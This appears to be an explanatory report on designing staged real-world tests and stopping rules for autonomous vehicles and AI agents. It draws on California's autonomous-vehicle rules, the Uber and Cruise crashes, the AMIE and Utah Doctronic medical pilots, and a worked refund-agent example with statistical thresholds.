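California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) proposed new rules in April 2025, revised them twice after public comment, and adopted them on 28 April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises the rules. A manufacturer must first test with a safety driver, then without one, and only then apply for commercial deployment. The table gives the mileage for vehicles intended to run without a driver.

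| Stage | What the manufacturer must have done first | Cars and light vans | Vehicles over 10,000 pounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | Tests in controlled conditions that imitate the operational design domain | No public-road mileage | No public-road mileage |
| Testing without a driver | Public-road miles with a safety driver | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Commercial deployment | Further public-road miles without a driver | 50,000 | 500,000 |

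A heavy vehicle therefore needs a million test miles in total, at least 200,000 of them in California, according to the law-firm site Inside Global Tech. Vehicles that cannot exceed 25 miles per hour need only 10,000 miles at each stage. Robotaxi companies must also meet the state Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements, which the new rules leave unchanged, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

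A manufacturer can reach the minimum mileage quickly. Fifty cars that each drive 100 miles a day cover 50,000 miles in ten days. That distance is far too short to measure the rate of fatal crashes, since Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each death on the road. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* for testing requires the miles to be spread throughout the operational design domain, and the applicant must report its collisions, system failures and hard braking over the previous year. But the rules set no number of failures that would disqualify an applicant. The DMV judges whether the risk is unreasonable with the help of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough.

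In California, a manufacturer that already tests without a driver must drive another 25,000 miles with a safety driver, or 250,000 in a heavy vehicle, before it can apply to make any of seven changes: a different level of automation, a new type of road, a new area, a top speed more than 15 miles per hour higher, different days or hours, the removal of a restriction such as one on driving in fog, or a new vehicle model. California treats each of these as a new exposure, regardless of how large the change is.

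A new version of the driving software is not among the seven, although it can change how the car behaves on every street at once. Manufacturers must state the version in their applications, and California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) explains that this lets officials track risks by version. Requiring 25,000 miles for each update would probably be unworkable, because it would also delay fixes. Still, the permit controls the software much less tightly than where and when the car drives.

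The 2026 rules also let the DMV take smaller steps than a suspension, such as reducing a fleet, limiting its area or hours, or putting drivers back in the cars. The DMV normally gives 15 days' notice of a suspension, but must act immediately if severe injury is substantially likely before an investigation could finish. To resume testing after a suspension, the manufacturer must describe how it has dealt with the deficiencies, but the reinstatement rule does not require new test miles to show that the repair works.

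### What disengagement reports measured

For years the public compared automated vehicles by their disengagements, the times when the automated mode switched off or the driver took over. The number was always hard to interpret, because a cautious driver who takes over early produces more disengagements than one who waits to see what the car will do, and a company can lower its rate by choosing easy streets. If managers reward a low count, they discourage safety drivers from intervening, even though that is their job.

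The California DMV has now dropped these reports. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* says they included precautionary and routine interventions and gave no meaningful insight into safety. Manufacturers, who had opposed expanding the reports, must instead report each month every time a test driver took over because a malfunction kept the system from driving reliably. They must also report driverless cars that get stuck in a traffic lane, and hard braking on roads with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or more. Hard braking is defined as a loss of speed of at least 3 metres per second, with deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second.

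The braking measure is the better of the new measures because a computer can apply it without human judgement. The failure measure depends on the manufacturer judging that something malfunctioned. If a driver grabs the wheel because the car is heading for a pedestrian, the software may have malfunctioned, or it may have worked as its engineers intended but been badly designed. The rules count degraded performance as a failure, which should cover many such cases, but the company makes the first classification.

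### How Waymo decides that a release is ready

A software update needs no new permit, so the company has to do much of the checking. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), who work at Waymo, describe the twelve criteria Waymo applies to each candidate release in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*.

Six of them concern how the car drives. In simulated conflicts that other road users start, engineers compare the car with a model of a sober driver who is looking at the danger. They predict its collisions per million miles, by severity, and compare them with a human benchmark. They also examine how often it stops improperly or gets stranded, whether it obeys traffic law, how it behaves around pedestrians and cyclists, and how it handles situations likely to cause serious injury. They track how often they are still discovering new situations of this last kind, because a high rate suggests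 that many remain unknown.

The other six criteria concern how thoroughly the company looks for faults and deals with them: hazard analysis, cybersecurity, checks against written requirements, handling bugs according to the worst harm they could plausibly cause, deadlines for unresolved risks, and monitoring cars in service. The monitoring team can suspend all or part of the service.

Waymo sets or reconfirms the targets before each evaluation. The specialist responsible for each method proposes a target and later reports the result. A committee of senior staff then makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides whether to approve the release. The board also approves the conditions the cars may drive in, how quickly the new version spreads through the fleet, how many miles the fleet may drive, and how those miles are divided among cities. The mileage limit caps exposure. In a hypothetical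 case, if the evidence suggested between 0.1 and 0.4 serious crashes per million miles, a cap of 500,000 miles would keep the expected number of serious crashes at or below 0.2.

No criterion takes formal precedence, and missing one target does not automatically block a release. Favarò and colleagues defend this because no single method can establish safety, and they add that single events have blocked a deployment and restricted an active one. The argument is reasonable for a system with so many ways to fail, but it leaves a lot of discretion to people whose employer wants to expand. The members of a clinical trial's data monitoring committee, by contrast, are independent of the sponsor. Certified experts who did not develop the methods write Waymo's safety case, but they too work inside the company.

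Outsiders can't check the decisions because the paper leaves out the target values. The reason it gives is that industry and regulators first need to agree on which measures to use, and Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) confirms that they haven't. Publishing the targets, even after each release, would let others see whether the company had met them or changed them.

### Tempe, 2018: a driver as the only safeguard

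On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver was at the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash and published its findings in November 2019.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded its record of her earlier movements each time the classification changed, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. The software's designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, the software predicted an imminent collision. Uber had programmed it to delay emergency manoeuvres by one second so that the car would not brake violently for false alarms. After that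 second, the car could only sound an alert and begin to slow down. It was travelling at about 39 miles per hour when it hit her.

Full braking at 1.2 seconds would have been too late to prevent the collision, but a simple calculation suggests it would have roughly halved the car's speed. The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking, but Uber switched it off whenever the automated system was driving and relied on the driver instead. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the encounter, and its system avoided the collision in 17 of them. The missing entry condition was that no existing safeguard be disabled until a tested replacement is working.

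The driver had been looking at a phone, and her eyes were off the road for about a third of the trip, including most of the last six seconds. The Board named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its drivers, and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop checking a machine that usually works. Uber had put two people in each car until the autumn before the crash, when it switched to one. A camera recorded the driver, but managers rarely reviewed the recordings.

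Uber's test division had no formal safety plan and no safety department, so when it removed the second person, no process required anyone to ask which hazard that person had been controlling. The Board also criticised Arizona for insufficient oversight of testing.

### San Francisco, 2023: what the regulator was not told

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, already had California's permission to run driverless cars commercially. In August 2023, after a collision with a fire engine, the DMV asked it to halve its fleet while officials investigated, and Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 cars by day and 150 by night. This cap limited how many cars could malfunction but did not change what each one would do after a crash.

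On 2 October a human driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car started to pull over to the kerb, as it would after a minor bump. It dragged the woman, who was trapped underneath, about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

Pulling over is a safeguard against blocking traffic, but here it caused a second injury because nothing required the car to locate the pedestrian before it moved. A suitable stopping condition would have kept the car still after any contact with a pedestrian until a human had checked the scene.

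Cruise met the DMV the next day. According to the DMV, the video Cruise showed ended with the first stop, and officials learned of the dragging only later, from another agency. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment, citing danger to the public and misrepresentation of safety information. Cruise maintained that it had shown the full video. A law firm it hired reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to do so over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging aloud. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report on the crash, and agreed to pay $500,000.

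Whichever account of the meeting is right, the regulator's decision depended on what the company chose to point out. The new rules partly correct this. Manufacturers must give the DMV the full crash report that they send to federal regulators, and the DMV can now suspend a manufacturer for failing to answer an information request. The safety case must also describe how the vehicle behaves after a crash. But the mandatory recorder only has to keep sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, which would not cover the period afterwards, when Cruise's car dragged the woman. The DMV can get later footage only if it knows to ask and the company has kept it.

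### Watching the supervisor

A safety driver performs best early in a programme, when the car makes frequent mistakes. If a better version needs help once in 10,000 miles and the driver covers 200 miles a day, the driver will go about 50 working days between interventions but must still react within a second or two. The job gets harder as the software improves. People who oversee a refund agent face the same problem if they approve thousands of correct decisions in a row.

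Test pilots have some protection from this because they work through short, rehearsed manoeuvres in which they expect trouble, while engineers on the ground watch the same measurements. The Navy's rule that an exercise ends when someone loses situational awareness also allows for failures of human attention, just as a rule might allow for a radio failure.

California requires safety drivers to have situational awareness and be able to take over immediately. It checks their driving records and requires training in hazardous situations. For remote drivers, who control a car from elsewhere, the California DMV also asks manufacturers to assess the risk of fatigue and explain how they will reduce it. Its rules for safety drivers include limits on working hours for those in heavy vehicles. Surprisingly, eight years after Tempe, they don't require anyone to monitor the drivers' attention during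 the drive.

After the crash, Uber went back to two people per car and installed a system that monitored the driver's attention in real time. Such monitoring has to trigger a response, since Uber already had a camera in 2018 and it did not prevent the crash. A test plan could specify, for example, that two seconds with eyes off the road sets off an alarm, and that a second alarm within an hour ends the driver's shift. A camera can show where drivers are looking but not whether they have noticed a pedestrian, so the car also needs working emergency brakes.

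## Deciding when a test may begin and how small to start

Testers should first list what could go wrong and who would suffer, choose a safeguard for each hazard, and state what evidence they need before the first real case. If Uber had kept a list pairing each hazard with its safeguard, it could hardly have taken the second person out of its test cars without asking what that person was there to prevent. Next, testers should exclude the people and uses for which they lack the evidence. They should wait until then to decide how much the system may do on its own and to cap the number of cases, because it is hard to set a cap before knowing how much harm a single case can do.

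### From a hazard list to entry conditions

When listing possible harms, it is safer to go through everyone a case can affect and ask what they could lose. A list that starts from the system's known faults tends to leave out people nobody had in mind. With the retailer's refund agent, for example, an impostor who has broken into a customer's account can request that customer's refund on a different card. The account holder isn't part of the conversation, hasn't agreed to anything, and may not notice for weeks.

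| Hazard | Who bears it | Safeguard | Evidence needed before the first payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays a refund that the policy forbids | The retailer | The payment software rejects any refund above $200 | The software has rejected test payments of $201 |
| The agent refuses a refund that the retailer owes | The customer | Every refusal includes a link to a member of staff | Test customers have used the link and had an answer within a working day |
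| An impostor diverts a refund | The account holder | The payment software pays only to the original card | Attempts to change the card have failed |
| The agent reveals one customer's order to another | The customer whose order it is | The agent can open only the orders of the customer who has logged in | Security staff have tried to reach another account's orders and failed |

Most of these safeguards are in ordinary software, which works the same way however the agent behaves. An instruction telling the agent never to pay more than $200 would be weaker, since a persistent customer might talk the agent out of it. The appeal link is the weakest of the four because it protects only the customers who use it. The $200 limit does not block a forbidden refund of $150, so the retailer also needs the reviewers to check every payment.

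The last column lists entry conditions for the safeguards, but the agent needs its own. The retailer could take 400 past requests and have two experienced members of staff decide them afresh without seeing the agent's answers. The condition might be that, judged against these new decisions, the agent pays no more forbidden refunds and refuses no more valid ones than the staff who first handled the requests. The sample must resemble the requests in the coming test. If all 400 date from January, when people return Christmas presents, they are a poor guide to a test in June.

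Suppose only six of the 400 requests are in Spanish. The retailer knows almost nothing about how the agent handles Spanish, and it can either collect more examples or leave those requests with staff. Exclusions like this are easy to make at the start of a test, but the results won't apply to the excluded group, and somebody has to recognise an excluded case when it arrives. Some cases become recognisable only partway through a conversation, for instance when a customer who wants a refund for a kettle mentions that it caught fire. The agent therefore needs a way to hand over a conversation that has already begun.

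### How much the system may do on its own

Testers usually move through four levels of autonomy, each of which gives them information that the previous one could not.

| Level | What happens | What the testers can learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running silently | The system receives real cases, but nobody acts on its output | How often it agrees with current decisions on the cases that actually arrive | How people respond to it, and what its decisions would have led to |
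| Advising | A person sees the output and decides | Whether people read the advice, follow it and catch its mistakes | How the system performs without correction |
| Acting, with every case reviewed | The system decides, and a person checks each decision | How often it makes mistakes that have real consequences | Mistakes the reviewers miss, rare events, and harm that appears after the stage ends |
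| Acting, with samples reviewed | A person checks a fraction of the decisions | Whether performance holds up at high volume and over time | Most individual mistakes, and faults that affect few cases |

Silent running is not yet a real-world test as defined here, because the system's output cannot affect anyone. It is the source of evidence for starting one that takes the fewest resources. It works better for a system that reads scans than for one that holds conversations, because a silent chatbot can only read patients' replies to someone else's questions.

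At the third level, the protection a reviewer provides depends a good deal on whether they check a decision before or after it takes effect. A retailer can sometimes recover a mistaken payment the next day, but a patient can't reverse taking a pill. A doctor who reviews a prescription a week later therefore protects future patients more than the one who received it.

Sampling saves labour but can miss rare faults. If a fault affects ten cases in a month and reviewers check a random 5% of all cases, the chance that they see none of the ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Testers can reduce that chance by checking more of the riskier cases, such as refunds close to the limit.

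The best starting level is usually the lowest one that can answer the questions still open after laboratory work. It can differ for different things the system does.

### AMIE: 100 patients in Boston

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is Google's experimental medical chatbot. Its earlier studies used actors as patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it with real patients between April and November 2025 at a large primary care practice belonging to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before an urgent care appointment. It asked about their symptoms, then presented possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor, who received a transcript and a summary.

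The researchers gave AMIE a different level of autonomy for each task. It conducted the conversation itself while a doctor watched, and it offered its list of possible diagnoses as advice. It also wrote a management plan, covering tests, treatment and follow-up, which the researchers showed to neither the patient nor the treating doctor. Evaluators who did not know which plans were AMIE's found no significant difference from the doctors' plans in safety or appropriateness, but rated AMIE's as less practical and less cost-effective. Because this part of the study was a silent run, the researchers learned of these weaknesses without exposing any patient to them.

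The AMIE study strictly limited who could take part. Clinic staff had already established that the patients did not need emergency care. Participants had to be adults who were existing patients of the practice, had a single complaint and spoke English as their primary language. They also had to use a computer or similar device, not a mobile phone. The researchers excluded mental health complaints because they had not validated AMIE for these in simulation. They excluded patients known to be pregnant because of constraints from the hospital's ethics board.

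Seven internal medicine doctors took turns as supervisors, following each chat live through a shared screen. Their training covered four stopping conditions:

- immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else
- significant emotional distress related to the AI
- potential for clinical harm, in the supervisor's judgement
- a request from the patient to end the session

The third is much less precise than a count of forbidden refunds, and two supervisors could apply it differently. It is still defensible here, because a qualified doctor watched every message and could act within seconds.

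The study began with ten patients and five treating doctors. Recruitment then paused, as planned, while hospital staff read all the data, including the transcripts, to check that the supervision worked. They did not change the protocol. The researchers had also decided in advance to stop enrolment at 100 completed chats or 200 consenting patients, whichever came first. Without the limit on patients, they could have kept exposing new patients to a failing system until 100 chats were completed.

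Of the 114 patients who started a chat, 100 finished. Seven dropped out because of protocol deviations or technical trouble on their side, and five because AMIE's system failed. The other two turned out to be ineligible during the conversation, one for a reason related to pregnancy and one for a mental health complaint. Screening by medical record had missed both because the reason for the visit in the clinic's records differed from what the patient wanted to discuss.

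No supervisor stopped a chat under the four conditions. This is encouraging, but 100 chats without a stop would also be common if the true rate were one in 100. The number of stops also measures only how often the supervising doctors thought it necessary to interrupt, not how often AMIE was wrong. Supervisors spoke to the patient after each chat and were expected to correct any errors or invented facts, and errors handled this way did not count as stops.

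AMIE's diagnostic accuracy was good for a system that couldn't examine patients or read their records. Its list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its first suggestion was right in 56%, according to Google's own account, *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026). The safeguard of having a doctor read the transcript was less reliable. In 16 of the 60 surveys that treating doctors returned, they said they had no chance to look at the transcript or summary before the appointment. A plan that relies on a person reading the system's advice should measure whether the person reads it.

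The researchers also changed the underlying model during the study. The system had become slow after 50 encounters, so they replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash, expecting only minimal loss of performance. But the ten-patient pilot had tested only the first model. Strictly speaking, the study provides about 50 chats' worth of evidence on each version. Repeating the ten-patient pause after the switch would have been a simple precaution.

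The design supports a larger trial under similar supervision, which is what Google plans. It provides little evidence about emergencies because the clinic had excluded them beforehand. The study doesn't show whether AMIE would recognise a heart attack in a patient who describes it as indigestion, or what a patient would do after false reassurance with no doctor on the call. The participants were also younger than the clinic's usual urgent care patients, more than half of whom were over 60. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam point out that the study had no comparison group and took place at a single centre, so it can't establish that patients fared better than they would have without the chatbot.

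### Utah: renewing prescriptions

In Utah's test with the company Doctronic, the AI system makes decisions that take effect. Since January 2026 it has handled requests to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. It verifies the patient's identity, reads a photograph of the pill bottle, checks dispensing records, and asks about symptoms, side effects and other drugs. It may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but may not start a new drug or change a dose. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. The state agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules against the company for 12 months.

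Most of the evidence before launch came from a different task. Doctronic's proposal cites a study of 500 telehealth urgent care consultations, in which the system's treatment plan agreed with the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. The company's chief executive co-wrote the study. Urgent care mostly deals with new complaints, whereas the main danger in a renewal is that something has changed since the last prescription, such as the patient's kidney function. A silent run on a few hundred past renewal requests would have been more relevant. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), which summarises a commentary in a medical journal, also describes the evidence before deployment as limited.

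Fortune (2026) reported that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication, but the agreement sets the number at 250 patients in total. The list of permitted drugs has 192 entries in nine classes, so 250 per class would have meant 2,250 reviewed renewals. That would have been the better design. If requests were spread evenly over the list, 250 patients would bring only six or seven requests for the five anti-clotting drugs, which can cause dangerous bleeding.

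The agreement sets out three phases. In the first, which covers 250 patients, a doctor approves each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every decision after the system has issued the prescription. From then on, they review 5 to 10% of renewals each month, and Doctronic's proposal sets no upper limit on the number of patients. The proposal lists what the company will measure, including how often doctors agree with the system, but sets no pass mark. If the proposal were followed literally, doctors would stop approving renewals in advance after the 250th patient, regardless of the results.

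In practice the state has been more cautious. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of its medical licensing board signed a letter asking it to suspend the pilot, objecting among other things that the board had learned of the agreement only afterwards (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state refused, saying that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) also requires the system to demonstrate "consistent safety" before the second phase. That is a better rule than a count of patients, but the response does not define consistent safety, so the decision remains a matter of judgement.

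Critics on the state's medical and pharmacy boards also raised concerns about particular drugs. The state responded on 6 May, four months after the pilot began, with a proper list of hazards and safeguards in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026).

| Drug | Main concern | Proposed safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Flecainide, for irregular heartbeat | Risks of drugs that alter heart rhythm | Remove it from the list |
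| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, against clots | Bleeding | Ask about signs of bleeding, new painkillers and planned procedures, and send any "yes" to a doctor; require a doctor's visit at about day 90 |
| Prednisone and methylprednisolone, against inflammation | Repeated short courses; effects on blood sugar, bones and adrenal glands | Never renew a short course automatically; require a visit at day 60 for long-term prednisone |
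| Chlorthalidone, for high blood pressure | Disturbed blood salts | Require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a visit at day 90 |

The memorandum describes the original list as excluding drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, yet it proposes laboratory tests for several drugs on that list. Reviewing each drug's hazards before launch would probably have exposed the inconsistency.

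It also considers whether to exclude patients with incomplete medical records. Dispensing records show which drugs a patient collected, but usually not recent blood tests or a new diagnosis. The state could have barred patients unless Doctronic could obtain their full medical records or they accepted a free video appointment. It chose instead to have the company recommend these options and record why patients decline them. About 22% of Utah adults have no regular primary care provider, by one estimate in the memorandum, so a strict rule might have excluded the people with most to gain. This argument has some merit, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy concedes that missing records matter most in chronic care, which is what the pilot covers.

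TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. They considered 31% of the referrals overcautious. Out of every 100 requests, about six would have led to a renewal that a doctor was not ready to approve, and about nine went to a doctor unnecessarily. Yesil (2026), in *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills*, reports that agreement rose to 97% after a second review, but warns that agreement with doctors does not prove that patients avoid harm.

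The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, as Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes, and the sample was small. The state has since begun an independent evaluation. Its slides for the medical board, State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, report that reviewers agreed with the system as often as they agreed with one another. But a doctor who relies on the history the system collected may not notice a question it failed to ask, so two such doctors can agree and both be wrong.

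Utah had received no reports of serious safety incidents about three months into the pilot, according to its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's updates page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk from its disagreements with doctors as "minor-to-moderate" at worst. Outside testers who attacked the system found possible weaknesses, but the state thought these were unlikely to harm ordinary users.

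Those figures support continuing the first phase but are less reassuring about the third. Doctronic's founders spoke of tens of thousands of patients in the first year. If the system approved 20,000 renewals and doctors checked 10% of them, 18,000 would go unchecked. At the early rate of disagreement, a doctor would have wanted more information for about 1,600 of these. Most of those 1,600 renewals would probably do no harm, but the state should decide beforehand how many such cases it will accept. In October 2026, Yesil still described the reduction in oversight as a plan.

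*Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots by three more companies: Legion, Nolla and August AI. Some of these will go beyond renewals to first prescriptions for acne, and Doctronic's results provide little evidence about those. Legion's terms include clearer exclusions than Doctronic's did at first. The Utah Department of Commerce bars Legion's system from handling antipsychotics and benzodiazepines, and requires it to pass a patient to a clinician at any sign of suicidality, mania or pregnancy.

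### The refund agent's first stage

In the retailer's plan, the agent first runs silently on live requests, then spends two weeks recommending decisions while staff make every payment. If it meets the entry conditions, it starts paying refunds itself, and reviewers check every decision by the end of the next working day.

The earlier example capped this stage at 500 requests, which put up to $100,000 at risk. Suppose the finance director will risk no more than $60,000. With a limit of $200 per request, the cap would then be 300 requests. The expected loss is far smaller. If the agent wrongly paid 2% of those requests, at an average of $80, the retailer would lose $480. The cap limits the loss if the 2% estimate is badly wrong, for instance because customers have found a trick that works every time.

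The $60,000 is a true maximum only if the payment software does the counting and allows just one payment per request. Otherwise a customer could collect $600 in three instalments. Refusals also count towards the 300, which limits the direct harm to customers too. Each request can lead to a forbidden payment or a wrongful refusal but not both, so the two together can't exceed $60,000.

The pace needs a limit too. At one request every five minutes, the agent would get through 300 in just over three working days, and almost 200 decisions could be waiting for review at once. With a limit of 30 a day, the stage lasts ten working days, and at most 60 decisions are waiting at once. This cuts the most the retailer could lose before the reviewers catch up from about $38,000 to $12,000.

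Throughout the test, staff continue to handle requests in languages the retailer has barely tested, requests that mention an injury or a fire, and requests from customers who ask for a person. The $200 cap does not limit the harm from a leaked address or the loss of a customer who never comes back, so the retailer has to rely on the access restrictions and the appeal link for those hazards. Because 300 ordinary requests may include no impostor, staff should pose as impostors in a rehearsal before the stage begins.

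When the count reaches 300, the software sends all further requests to staff. The agent starts paying again only after the payments manager compares the results with the written conditions for the next stage and approves the move. If the manager is on holiday or the reviewers are behind, staff keep handling all requests and customers wait a little longer.

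## Choosing the numbers at which a test stops

The retailer's first stage ends after 300 requests at the latest, but testers still have to choose how many errors would end it sooner. If the limit is too low, bad luck will halt a sound agent (a false stop), while too high a limit will let a bad agent run to the end of the stage. Testers can calculate both risks beforehand for errors they are willing to let accumulate, but some events are so grave that the first one should stop the test.

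### Events that stop a test at once

If the refund agent shows one customer's order to another even once, its access restriction has failed, and the retailer has no reason to wait for a second case before stopping the test. The same is true if a refund reaches a new card. A forbidden refund of $60 is different, because staff make that mistake too, and one case is little evidence of how often the agent makes it.

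A rule that stops a test at the first event works only if the event almost never happens in an acceptable system. If an event has probability *p* in each case, the chance of at least one in *n* cases is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If an agent pays forbidden refunds in 1% of requests, the rule has a 95% chance of stopping the test within 300 requests. To keep the chance of a false stop below 5% over 300 requests, the acceptable rate has to be lower than about one in 6,000.

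A limit of one serious reaction suits trials in healthy volunteers, who rarely end up in hospital during a short trial, but not trials with thousands of sick patients. *Safety Monitoring in Clinical Trials* recommends that sponsors set criteria for serious events before a trial starts, even if it has no comparison group. Conditions that stop a test after one event also need review whenever the test grows. An event that occurs on average once in 100,000 requests has a 0.3% chance of occurring at least once in 300 requests, but a 63% chance in 100,000.

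### What a clean run shows

Suppose the agent handles 100 requests without a serious error. If its true error rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean run would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. If the rate were 3%, the chance would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or slightly under 5%. Statisticians conventionally treat a rate as excluded if it would have produced so good a result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives this test is the one for which

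(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. If no events occur in 100 cases, the upper limit on the rate is about 3%, and if none occur in 300, it is about 1%. Excluding a rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases with no events.

The medical literature first discussed the rule in 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, and drug companies use it to set an upper limit on the rate of side effects that didn't appear in their trials. The rule also applies to subgroups, where the limit is often worryingly high. If only 40 of the retailer's 300 requests were for more than $150, and none of those 40 went wrong, the upper limit on the failure rate for such requests would be about 7%. AMIE's 100 chats without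 a safety stop are compatible with a true rate of safety stops of up to 3%.

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* explains that testers who want more certainty can replace 0.05 with a smaller number. At 99% confidence the limit is about 4.6/n. A single error also raises the number of cases needed, because the 95% limit after one error is about 4.7/n. A tester who hoped to exclude an error rate of one in 1,000 with 3,000 cases, but sees one error, needs about 4,700 cases in total.

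The rule assumes that someone would have noticed an event if one had occurred. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a report that mentions no harms to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, in how many patients and for how long. If the retailer re-examines only payments, its 300 requests provide no evidence about wrongful refusals.

For rare harms, the required numbers become very large. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far automated vehicles would have to drive to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which the vehicles would have to drive without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

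That is the best case, since it assumes no deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculate that testers would have to observe about (1.96 / 0.2)², or 96, deaths to estimate a death rate of this size to within 20%. That would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Testing the injury rate takes far fewer miles. Human drivers cause 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and about 4 million miles without an injury would match that rate.

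At the same pace, a larger fleet of 3,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in about five months. But if the cars were several times as dangerous as human drivers, more people would die during the test than if humans had driven those miles. Each new software version also makes it harder to justify counting miles driven on earlier versions. Road tests can therefore put useful bounds on the rates of injuries and minor crashes before a wide release, but estimates of the death rate have to rely partly on simulation and on early signs such as hard braking.

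### How many errors are too many

Most errors in the retailer's test are of the countable kind. Suppose the retailer decides that it can tolerate serious errors, here forbidden refunds, in 1% of requests but not in 3%. In 300 requests, an agent at 1% will make three on average and an agent at 3% will make nine. The limit should lie between these numbers, and the Poisson formula, which describes how counts of rare independent events vary, helps to place it. If the average is *m*, the chance of exactly *k* events is

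e⁻ᵐ × mᵏ / k!

With m = 3, the chances of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 errors are 5.0%, 14.9%, 22.4%, 22.4%, 16.8%, 10.1% and 5.0%. They add up to 96.6%. If the retailer stops at seven errors, it will therefore halt a sound agent about 3.4% of the time. The same sum with m = 9 comes to 21%, so the limit catches an agent at 3% about 79% of the time. (The exact binomial calculation gives 3.3% and 80%.)

| Stop at | False stops (true rate 1%) | Stops if the true rate is 2% | Detection (true rate 3%) |
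|---|---|---|---|
| 5 errors | 18.5% | 71% | 95% |
| 6 errors | 8.4% | 55% | 88% |
| 7 errors | 3.4% | 39% | 79% |
| 8 errors | 1.2% | 26% | 68% |
| 9 errors | 0.4% | 15% | 54% |

Each step down the table gives less protection but more convenience. The retailer could reasonably choose six, because a false stop would only mean a few days in which staff handle refunds as they did before. A hospital might accept a higher limit, because withdrawing a useful diagnostic tool would harm patients. Statistics can't settle which limit to choose, but anyone who chooses from the table has to accept a stated risk of stopping when they shouldn't and a stated risk of continuing when they shouldn't.

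Only adding more cases can both reduce false stops and improve detection. With 600 requests and a limit of 11 errors, the false-stop rate is about 4% and the detection rate is 97%, but the test exposes twice as many customers.

The calculation also shows a flaw in the earlier example of a precisely worded condition, which set the limit at five forbidden refunds in 500 requests. An agent that gives forbidden refunds in 1% of requests would reach that limit 56% of the time. The limit would suit a retailer that tolerates a rate of no more than about 0.4%.

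Wrongful refusals need to be counted separately. If the same limits apply to them and the two kinds of error are independent, the chance of stopping a sound agent rises from 3.4% to 6.6%. Martens, Lian and Logan (2025), in *TITE-Safety*, note that clinical trials commonly use a separate rule for each harm, which inflates the overall rate of false stops. They knew of no published method for monitoring several harms jointly. The practical answer is to use few rules and add up their chances of a false stop before the test.

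### Reviewing the count more than once

If the retailer waits until request 300 to add up the errors, an agent with a 3% error rate will have made nine on average. Reviews after 100 and 200 requests can catch it earlier. The limits must be lower at these reviews, since fewer errors will have had time to occur. Suppose the limits are four errors at request 100, six at 200 and seven at 300.

| Review after | Stop at | A 1% agent first reaches a limit here | A 3% agent first reaches a limit here |
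|---|---|---|---|
| 100 requests | 4 errors | 1.9% | 35% |
| 200 requests | 6 errors | 1.0% | 24% |
| 300 requests | 7 errors | 1.9% | 22% |
| Total | | 4.8% | 81% |

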